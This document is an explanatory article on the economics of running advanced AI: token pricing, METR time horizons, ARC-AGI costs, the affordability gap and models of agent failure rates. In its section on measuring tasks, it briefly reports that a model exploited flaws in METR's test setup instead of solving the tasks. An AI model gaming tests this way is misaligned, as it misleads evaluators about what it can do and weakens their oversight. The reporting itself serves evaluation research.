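# Whether the first human-level AI could be too expensive to run at scale

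## What it costs to run an AI, and how the question arises

Human-level AI, in its plain sense, is a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can. Some writers also require it to be affordable, but in the plain sense a system may count as human-level even if a day of its work costs far more than a day of a person's. Ordinary software seldom raises this problem, because once it is written, running another copy costs almost nothing. Every use of a large AI model, however, takes a measurable amount of computation, and some uses take a great deal. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model cost thousands of dollars per task to run on a set of visual puzzles. Since then, researchers have argued over whether the first human-level systems will cost more than the people whose work they match, and for how long.

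### Training, inference and tokens

A developer pays for computation first to train a model and then to run it. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and practice problems through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the trained model to do work is called inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers but has to pay for inference with every use.

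Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on computation for training and research in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. The training and research bill would add about $4 to the cost of each hour of work if spread over a billion hours, and $410 if spread over ten million. So training could make an AI expensive if hardly anyone used it, but inference is the cost that matters for a system used across an economy.

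AI providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) puts at roughly three to four characters. They quote prices per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the model reads) and a higher rate for output (what it writes), often five or six times the input rate. Output costs more because the chips can process a whole prompt at once, but generating each new token takes another pass through the model.

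Prices vary widely between models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a log of model prices, recorded the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He listed the smallest models from both companies at $0.10 and $0.50, one-eightieth as much.

### Why the price of a token says little about the price of an answer

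A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so to do more computation on a harder problem, it has to write more tokens. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next. Developers of reasoning models therefore train them to write out working before they answer, including plans, trial solutions, checks and fresh starts. Users of OpenAI's models never see the raw working, but they pay for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, explains that the hidden tokens count as output on the bill and can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands for one response. In the guide's sample bill, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are hidden. A user who sets the output limit too low can pay for the working and get no answer.

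Inference scaling means getting better results by using more computation each time a model runs. Most providers now sell it as a setting. Willison tests new models by having them draw a pelican on a bicycle, and GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost him 11.55 cents at the "high" setting and 88.71 cents at "max". The price per token was the same at both settings, but the model generated more text at "max".

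Differences between models can be just as large. Willison reproduces figures from Artificial Analysis, which runs a fixed set of tests on each new model and publishes the cost. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list prices, $10 and $50, yet the tests cost $5,324 on Astra and $13,129 on Fable. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had list prices a fifth as high, but the tests cost $2,407, nearly half as much as on Astra. Comparisons of AI with human labour therefore have to use the cost of a finished task.

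### The cost of a task

To a first approximation that cost is a product:

cost of a task = tokens per attempt × price per token × number of attempts

(Input tokens add a term of the same shape, which can be substantial for an agent that keeps rereading its own notes and files. The example below leaves it out.)

Suppose a model attempts a programming job that would take a person two hours. If it writes 200,000 tokens, including hidden working, at $40 per million tokens, one attempt costs $8. If the model often fails, the user might have it try ten times and keep a version that passes the tests, which brings the total to $80. Making repeated attempts like this is called sampling, and the tests serve as the verifier, which distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

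In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord read a rate of about $120 an hour for software engineers off a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. At that rate, two hours of work cost $240. The cost ratio is the AI's bill divided by the person's pay, here $80/$240, or one third. It would have been one thirtieth with a single attempt and more than three with a hundred, making the same model at the same list price more expensive than the engineer. If there were no automatic tests and someone had to read through all the attempts, the AI's bill would also include that person's wages.

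The price per token is what a provider charges, while the cost is what the provider spends on chips, buildings and electricity to produce the token. Either can change without the other. When Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 per million tokens, it announced that both prices would double on December 1, 2026, for the same model. PitchBook's analysts think that some of the cheapest models sell for less than it costs to serve them. Price can also depend on speed. Anthropic charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times as fast.

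Outsiders can only roughly estimate how far prices exceed the cost of running an AI. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's inference in 2025 rests on a reported gross margin of 40%, which means customers paid about $1.67 for each dollar of computation that served them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that expense, for the first half of 2026, with revenue of $16.286 billion. The research firm Sacra reports that the ratio of revenue to compute expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, but warns that the expense covers more than serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate a gross margin. For Anthropic, at least, list prices are probably no more than two or three times the cost of serving. An error of that size can decide the answer when the cost ratio is close to one, but hardly matters when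 the ratio is a hundred.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Calculating a cost ratio requires the price of human labor for the same task, which depends on how long the task takes a person. Several arguments about cost take these times from METR, whose best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

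METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred. For the rest it relies on estimates. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* the model's horizon, the curve has the form

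probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, put o3's 50% horizon at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

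A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The horizon does not cover all two-hour jobs, because METR's tasks come mainly from computing and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, who would need longer than someone already familiar with the project.

The 50% figure also doesn't show how success varies between tasks, which directly affects cost. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would have been unnecessary on the tasks it always solved and probably wasted on those it always failed, whereas with a 50% chance on every attempt, a user would need two attempts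 on average.

Time horizons are also harder to measure for the most capable models. METR now marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited flaws in the test setup instead of solving the problem. Counting those runs as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Cost arguments based on time horizons are therefore more reliable for earlier, weaker models.

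The way METR measures the horizon raised the question of cost. Ord asked METR for its cost data and learned that it lets each model work until performance stops improving, with little regard for cost. The published trend therefore shows what the best models can do, but not how much they spend doing it. Ord reasoned that if each new model's longer horizon came partly from heavier spending per task, the trend could climb steadily while the longest tasks became too expensive to be practical.

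### The affordability gap

Suppose that at time 0 a system does some job at human level for the first time, at a cost *C*. A person would do the same job for *H*. Suppose also that the fixed-capability cost, meaning the lowest price at which anyone can buy that same level of performance, falls by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years the job costs *C*/*r*^*t*. Setting this equal to *H* and solving for *t* gives the affordability gap, the time from the first demonstration of an ability until its cost falls to that of human work:

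*t* = log(*C*/*H*) / log(*r*)

If an AI system starts out a hundred times as expensive as a person and its cost falls tenfold a year, it will match the person's cost in log(100)/log(10), or two, years. Epoch AI's essay gives an example with these numbers, in which the first AI able to replicate the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000, and the price drops to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a person would charge $500 for the same work, the AI would then cost the same as the person.

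A tenfold yearly decline is the fast end of the essay's very rough estimate of 5–10x. At fivefold, the gap would be 2.9 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate (*r* = 1.49), better chips alone would take eleven and a half years to eliminate the same hundredfold excess. A short gap therefore depends mostly on improvements in the models and in the software that runs them.

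Because of the logarithms, a high starting price lengthens the gap less than one might expect. If costs fall tenfold a year, raising *C*/*H* from a hundred to ten thousand extends the gap from two years to four. A slow decline in costs does more to extend it. If *C* starts below *H*, there is no gap.

The formula treats *r* and *H* as constants, but both may change. AI costs may fall more slowly as the easy savings run out, and wages may shift once AI competes for the work. The formula also describes one job at a time. The cost ratio will differ between, say, checking a contract and designing a chip, so AI may become cheaper than people in one occupation years before it does in another. AI also keeps gaining new abilities. If each new ability starts at about the same multiple of human cost, and costs keep falling at the same rate, everyday use will lag behind demonstrations by a constant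 amount of time. The lag will grow if that multiple rises from one model to the next.

Discussions of the subject often conflate three questions: whether the first human-level system will cost more than a person, how long that will last, and whether it will delay the system's effects on the world. Answering one does not necessarily settle the others. A system might cost a hundred times a person's pay and still be affordable two years later. Its effects might begin well before then, if some buyers will pay the high price or if the system's first job is to make its successors cheaper. And an AI that costs less than people on every task could still spread slowly because there are too few chips to run it.

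There are three main views. Ord finds moderate evidence that work at the limit of AI's ability is becoming more expensive relative to human work. If so, practical use will fall further and further behind what the best models can do. Others reply that such work already costs a small fraction of a person's pay, that costs have risen because the tasks have become longer, and that human-level AI should be cheap, or nearly so, from the start. Epoch AI's essay accepts that the price may be high at first but expects it to fall so quickly that it would be a problem for only a few years.

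## The puzzle test that cost thousands of dollars per task

The visual puzzles that made o3 so expensive in December 2024 come from ARC-AGI, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the first grids might contain green outlines, and the second grids the same outlines filled in with yellow. The test-taker then gets a new grid of green outlines and has two tries at producing the filled-in version.

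The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell takes one of ten colours. Every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and simple arithmetic, which children typically pick up before age four. Two people who tried a hidden set of the original puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, which is the human cost to compare with the AI's.

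### 1,024 attempts at every puzzle

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the foundation tested an unreleased version of o3, now known as o3-preview, on 100 puzzles that it had kept off the internet. At the cheaper of two settings, the model made six attempts at each puzzle and scored 75.7%. At the more expensive setting, it made 1,024 attempts per puzzle, used about 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, had scored 5%.

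Dividing the published token counts by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings. So at the expensive setting, o3-preview made more attempts at each puzzle rather than thinking longer on each attempt, and it wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle in total.

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from another model's price, and the estimate changed twice. The first was about $3,000 per puzzle. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive reasoning model, and the estimate rose to around $30,000, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thought o1-pro was the closer comparison because of the amount of computation involved. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which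 gives $4,560. The three estimates use the same token count but imply different prices, roughly $53, $530 and $80 per million tokens. All three are guesses at a retail price, not measurements of what OpenAI spent.

With the latest estimate, the cost ratio was about 900 at the expensive setting but only about five at the cheaper one, where a puzzle cost about $27. The other two estimates give ratios of 600 and 6,000 at the expensive setting. Running all 100 puzzles cost $2,680 at the cheaper setting and $456,000 at the expensive one, so each of the dozen or so extra puzzles that o3-preview solved cost about $38,000. Needing seven right answers in eight, rather than three in four, would have made the model absurdly expensive instead of somewhat expensive.

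The average cost also depended on the puzzles. On 400 public ones, the expensive setting cost $1,900 per puzzle, because the model wrote less than half as many tokens for each. ARC Prize concluded that o3-preview wasn't yet economical, but expected its abilities to compete with human work on price fairly soon.

### From $4,560 to two cents

At first, customers couldn't buy this ability. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, which had less computation available for each answer and hadn't been trained directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. Even so, o3 at medium was the strongest publicly available system ARC Prize had tested.

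In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. Willison quotes ARC Prize's announcement that this was about 390 times as efficient as o3-preview a year earlier. The model still cost more than twice as much as a person. By July 31, 2026, the cheapest models cost far less than a person. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a score of 89.0% at $0.02 per puzzle for a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

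| Date | Model | Score on the original ARC-AGI | Cost per puzzle | Cost ratio (person = $5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $27 | 5 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | 912 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 2.3 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 | 0.004 |

According to these figures, the cost per task fell below $5 between December 2025 and July 2026, 12 to 19 months after o3-preview. It may have done so slightly earlier, since $11.64 was the price of a record score and a cheaper model might have matched o3-preview's 87.5%. The affordability gap formula gives a more exact estimate of about 14 months. If costs had kept falling 390-fold a year, a cost ratio of 912 would have reached one after log(912)/log(390) = 1.14 years. Starting from $3,000 or $30,000 barely changes the result, because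 a higher starting price also means a faster fall to $11.64. At a tenfold yearly decline, the fast end of Epoch AI's estimate, the same ratio would have taken almost three years to reach one.

DeepSeek may sell below cost, but a person would be cheaper only if it charged less than 1/250 of its costs. The difference in scores is a bigger problem for the comparison, because a person who gets 97% right does better work than a model that gets 89%. But models have since closed that gap, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists several at 98.5% by November 2026.

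### How far the savings carry over

The drop to two cents overstates how quickly the ability became cheaper, because o3-preview was probably never the cheapest way to solve these puzzles. ARC Prize runs a contest on Kaggle, a website for programming competitions, with strict limits on computation. In December 2024, ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of low-compute entries could already score 81% on its private puzzles. Contestants build such programs solely for these puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, a later design that Chollet and colleagues describe, scores 45% with only 7 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model. Since a network this small can solve nearly half the puzzles, the test is a poor guide to what it would cost to run a system that can do a person's whole job.

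Developers also trained for the test. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allow this, since those puzzles exist to teach the format. But ARC Prize never tested a version without that training, so its effect on the score and the cost is unknown. In 2025, four leading developers began reporting ARC-AGI scores when they launched models. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green and magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to 3 and 6, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. Chollet and colleagues infer that the training data included many such puzzles. They believe this helps models on new puzzles of the same kind, but can't tell how much.

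If practice taught the models to find the rule with less searching, the price of solving ARC puzzles would have fallen faster than the price of work they weren't trained for. That is a good reason not to apply the 390-fold yearly decline to intellectual work in general. This concern matters less for jobs such as programming, which developers have at least as much reason to train their models for as a puzzle contest.

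The same pattern recurred on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format that ARC Prize released in 2025. The released version of o3 scored under 3%. Late that year, the company Poetiq wrote software that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers, which raised its score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. By the end of July 2026, ARC Prize had measured DeepSeek's small model at 61.4% for $0.04 per puzzle, less than one seven-hundredth of the price of Poetiq's system.

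In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought that engineering could close the remaining accuracy gap on these puzzles, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas. The foundation had promised to keep its contest going until someone produced an efficient, open-source program that scored 85%. Efficient programs reached that score within a year, whether through new science or only engineering. In the results that ARC Prize released on December 4, 2026, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and that all the winning programs can run offline.

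### A new test, and high prices again

In March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the static puzzles with small video games in ARC-AGI-3. The AI is not told the rules or the goal, and has to work out both by acting and watching what happens. The score compares the number of actions the AI takes with a human baseline, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July.

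Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly solved it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for $26,098 in one setup and 99.9% for $18,817 in another. These costs cover a full run through a set of unpublished games, so they aren't comparable with the earlier prices per puzzle. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person.

Astra cost less to run at higher reasoning effort, though more effort usually makes a model more expensive. In the first setup, a run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while the run at maximum effort cost little more than half as much and scored 62.7%. The software calls the model repeatedly during a game, and at maximum effort Astra finished in fewer moves, so it needed fewer calls and fewer tokens in total. Spending more on each step can therefore reduce the total cost of a long task if it prevents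 enough wasted steps.

The two setups differ in what information the model keeps. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses old parts of the conversation, so the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI had pressed for such a change, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a customer who wants the work done cheaply would use the adapter.

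Better software can matter even more than that. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model.

Astra was probably still more expensive than people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 participants and 135 games. The foundation paid participants $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people saw each game, so the average participant played about three, which cost around $50 a game. Many didn't finish, but even doubling the cost per game gives a total of less than $14,000 for all 135 games. Astra cost $18,817 for only some of them.

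GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard setup. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that its tokens cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's and the price of input already processed and stored fell from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. If GPT-6.2 Astra used no more tokens than its predecessor, a full run would cost about $15,000 at most.

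Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, doubts that such results will carry over to ordinary work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls success on ARC-AGI impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and expects the model to do best where answers are easy to verify. The game shows whether a player has finished a level, so the cost of Astra's attempts doesn't include paying people to check its work.

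Models that solve the old puzzles for cents can barely play the new games. DeepSeek's October model scored 94.5% on the original test and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. That gap may also close soon. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in the contest that ended in December. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built systems that run under strict limits on computation. Three months earlier, Astra's standard run had cost $26,098 and scored ten points lower, though on a different set of games.

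## The view that AI at the limit of its ability is becoming dearer than human work

In November 2024, a month before OpenAI showed o3, a journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter thought it increasingly likely that the first AI systems able to do advanced scientific research would cost more than the researchers they matched. The journalist compared them to cultured meat, which is real meat at the molecular level but costs orders of magnitude more than ordinary meat, at least at first. The worry came partly from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, which showed that each equal gain in accuracy on a mathematics test required multiplying the amount of computation. OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axis, so outsiders couldn't tell how expensive the top of the curve was.

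Ord has since developed this worry into an argument that AI is becoming more expensive than human labour for the hardest work the best models can do. By his own figures, AI does a good deal of other work very cheaply.

### The hourly cost of an AI agent

Longer tasks cost more whether a human or an AI does them, so the rising cost of AI work matters only if it rises faster than the cost of human work. Ord calculates a model's "hourly" cost by dividing the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon by the time the task takes a human. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, had a two-hour horizon, so its hourly cost is half the cost of running it on a two-hour task. If horizons and the cost of running models on these tasks both tripled every year, the hourly cost would stay the same. Ord found it plausible that costs were growing faster than horizons because, over the seven years of METR's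 trend, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens per task had grown about 100,000-fold, though efficiency gains had offset some of that growth.

METR spends too freely on its tests for its total bills to be a useful guide, so Ord used a chart on METR's page about GPT-5 that plots the time horizon a model reaches against the money spent on each task. Both scales are logarithmic. The human curve is nearly a straight line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The AI curves climb and then flatten.

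On a chart like this, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of one, and lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line that just touches its curve. He calls the point of contact the "sweet spot", where the model's hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, task length grows more than proportionally with spending, and beyond it less than proportionally. Further along, Ord marks a "saturation point", where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so 10% more money buys only 1% more length. He admits that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but he needed a way to mark where each plateau begins.

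At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for o3, all well below the engineer's $120. They cost far more near the limits of their ability. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for a task that an engineer would do for $180.

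Ord then compared the models and found that those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots, where the correlation was weak, and at their saturation points. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable growth in spending. If so, the trend tracks what is possible rather than what is practical, as Formula 1 does for cars.

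Suppose the hourly cost of AI at the limit of its ability is already above a human wage and doubles every year, while the cost of any given ability falls fivefold a year. By the formula for the affordability gap, each year's new abilities would take log(2)/log(5) = 0.43 years, or about five months, longer to become affordable than the previous year's, so everyday use would fall further behind.

Ord was puzzled by how expensive OpenAI's models looked. METR's page suggested that their costs were still estimates based on o1's prices, and he thinks the true costs could be several times lower. At a third of the price, o3 would cost $117 an hour at its full horizon, slightly less than the engineer. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest, which is consistent with the prices having been too high. The chart also shows the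 link between longer horizons and higher spending.

A bigger weakness is that Ord never plotted hourly cost against release date, although his claim is about change over time. He would like METR to do this, include more models and fit a proper trend line. One pair of his own numbers is hard to square with his claim, since Grok 4, from July 2025, had exactly the same lowest hourly cost as Sonnet 3.5, from 2024. Later analysts of METR's data dispute the method itself.

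The evidence that the curves flatten is firmer. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in its cybersecurity tests that every doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so even modest improvements on hard tasks take exponentially larger budgets. METR (2026) also depicts AI performance as levelling off faster with spending than human performance, and considers this accurate for most tasks today. Ord has since returned to the issue, asking whether an AI benefits as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time.

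### Why better models write more

Ord has a separate argument for why costs at the limit should keep rising. Developers make reasoning models through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes whatever led to right answers more likely. Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* separates two benefits of this training. The model does somewhat better with an answer of the same length, and it learns to use much longer answers well. In the example he examines, the second benefit was much larger but required answers about 30 times as long. He estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but the longer answers raise the cost of every use.

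Ord compared the two uses of computation with the o1 chart, which plots accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, against training computation in one panel and inference computation in the other. Both horizontal axes seem to span a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so the same gain requires twice as many factors of ten, and matching 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later curve for o3 fits this estimate, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

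Such poor returns were still good value while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total training cost. Ord gives the example of o3, which used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, perhaps for only a tenth more in total training cost. But xAI's launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training computation by 5.5, from two units to eleven. Ord also believed that pre-training had stalled, which left longer outputs as the main thing to scale. In the academic version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he expects most further gains from this kind of training to require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens, and deployment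 costs to rise accordingly.

Epoch AI replies that the 10,000-fold estimate rests on slopes read from a few data points, plotted on axes without numbers. The estimate is fragile, since taking the rise from 33% to 66% literally lowers it to about 4,300-fold. Slopes also depend on the training method. Epoch AI points to a study in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope of OpenAI's training line would eliminate the disadvantage that Ord measured. OpenAI had little reason to look for such improvements at the time of o1 and o3, when reinforcement learning was cheap.

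Epoch AI accepts the rest of the argument, that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by making longer outputs productive, though it expects falling prices to reduce the added cost. But longer outputs raise AI's cost per hour of human work only if their length grows faster than the time a person would need for the task. On its own cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI found that the computation an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, even when counting only the successful run that used the least computation on each task. A successful attempt at a ten-hour job should then cost about ten times as much as one at a one-hour job, as it would for a person. If that is right, AI's disadvantage on long tasks comes mainly from failed attempts.

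### The cost of failed attempts

A simple rule for how failure grows with length comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps, all of which had to go right, and the agent couldn't recover from a mistake. Success then declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% time horizon *h* is the half-life. For a task of length *t*,

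probability of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks.

Now suppose that a user reruns a failed job from the start until an attempt succeeds. Let *c* be the cost of an attempt per hour of human work and *w* the person's hourly wage. Each attempt costs *ct*, and the average number of attempts is one divided by the probability of success, so

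AI's expected cost per success = *c* × *t* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

The person costs *w* × *t*. Dividing one by the other gives a cost ratio of (*c*/*w*) × 2^(*t*/*h*), which doubles each time the task gets longer by *h*. The two costs are equal when 2^(*t*/*h*) = *w*/*c*, or

break-even length = *h* × log₂(*w*/*c*)

An AI with a two-hour horizon that costs $4 an hour, one thirtieth of the engineer's $120, would break even with the engineer on tasks of 2 × log₂(30), or about 10 hours. At that length, an attempt would cost about $39 and succeed one time in 30, so each success would cost about $1,180, the same as the engineer. On a 16-hour task, the AI would cost more than eight times as much as the engineer.

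Few users would retry a job 30 times, but the same threshold applies to someone who tries the AI once and hires the engineer if it fails. The attempt costs *ct* and saves *wt* if it works, so it is worth making whenever the chance of success is greater than *c*/*w*, which is one in 30 here.

In this model, longer horizons help more than lower prices. Cutting the AI's price tenfold extends the break-even length from 10 hours to about 16, while doubling the horizon extends it to 20. With a 16-hour horizon, the longest that METR can now measure reliably, the same thirtyfold cost advantage would give a break-even length of 79 hours, about two working weeks. But Ord's argument about hourly costs implies that the advantage may shrink as the horizon grows, which would reduce this gain. If the advantage fell from thirtyfold to fourfold, the break-even length at a 16-hour horizon would be 32 hours.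 An AI that costs $350 an hour for a single attempt would never break even with an engineer who costs $120 an hour.

### How quickly success falls with length

The exponential growth in retries depends on a constant failure rate, and METR's data don't fit that assumption very well. With a constant rate, the 80% time horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts it at between a sixth and a quarter.

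Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. It adds one number, *k*, to the formula:

probability of success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls over the course of a task when *k* is less than 1, so an agent that has survived the early part becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In response, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put *k* at about 0.6 for most models.

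The break-even length becomes *h* × (log₂(*w*/*c*))^(1/*k*). With *k* = 0.6, the AI in the example breaks even at about 28 hours instead of 10. Values of *k* from roughly 0.63 to 0.82, which match METR's gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, put the break-even length between 14 and 25 hours.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation. It treats a task's length like a chess player's rating, so a longer task is a stronger opponent and the agent doesn't have to complete every step in a chain. In the simplest form, the probability of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*), a special case of METR's curve. The expected number of attempts per success then grows only linearly with task length, and the same AI breaks even at 58 hours. The table gives the AI's expected cost per success under each rule.

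| Task length | Engineer's pay | Constant failure rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Length as a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $240 | $16 | $16 | $16 |
| 8 hours | $960 | $512 | $157 | $160 |
| 16 hours | $1,920 | $16,400 | $715 | $576 |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | $168 million | $10,500 | $3,360 |

The last two columns are almost identical at eight hours, but at 40 hours one is more than twice the engineer's pay and the other is well below it. METR's data are not enough to show which is more accurate. When Hamilton compared the Weibull with METR's curve on 14 models, each curve fitted seven models better, and the two differ mainly for very short and very long tasks, where data are scarce.

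It isn't clear that agents become more reliable as they work through a task. Some tasks may just be harder than others of the same length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same declining curve, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper. Running the same task several times helps to separate the explanations, and Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the analysis suggested a rising failure rate, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human task times.

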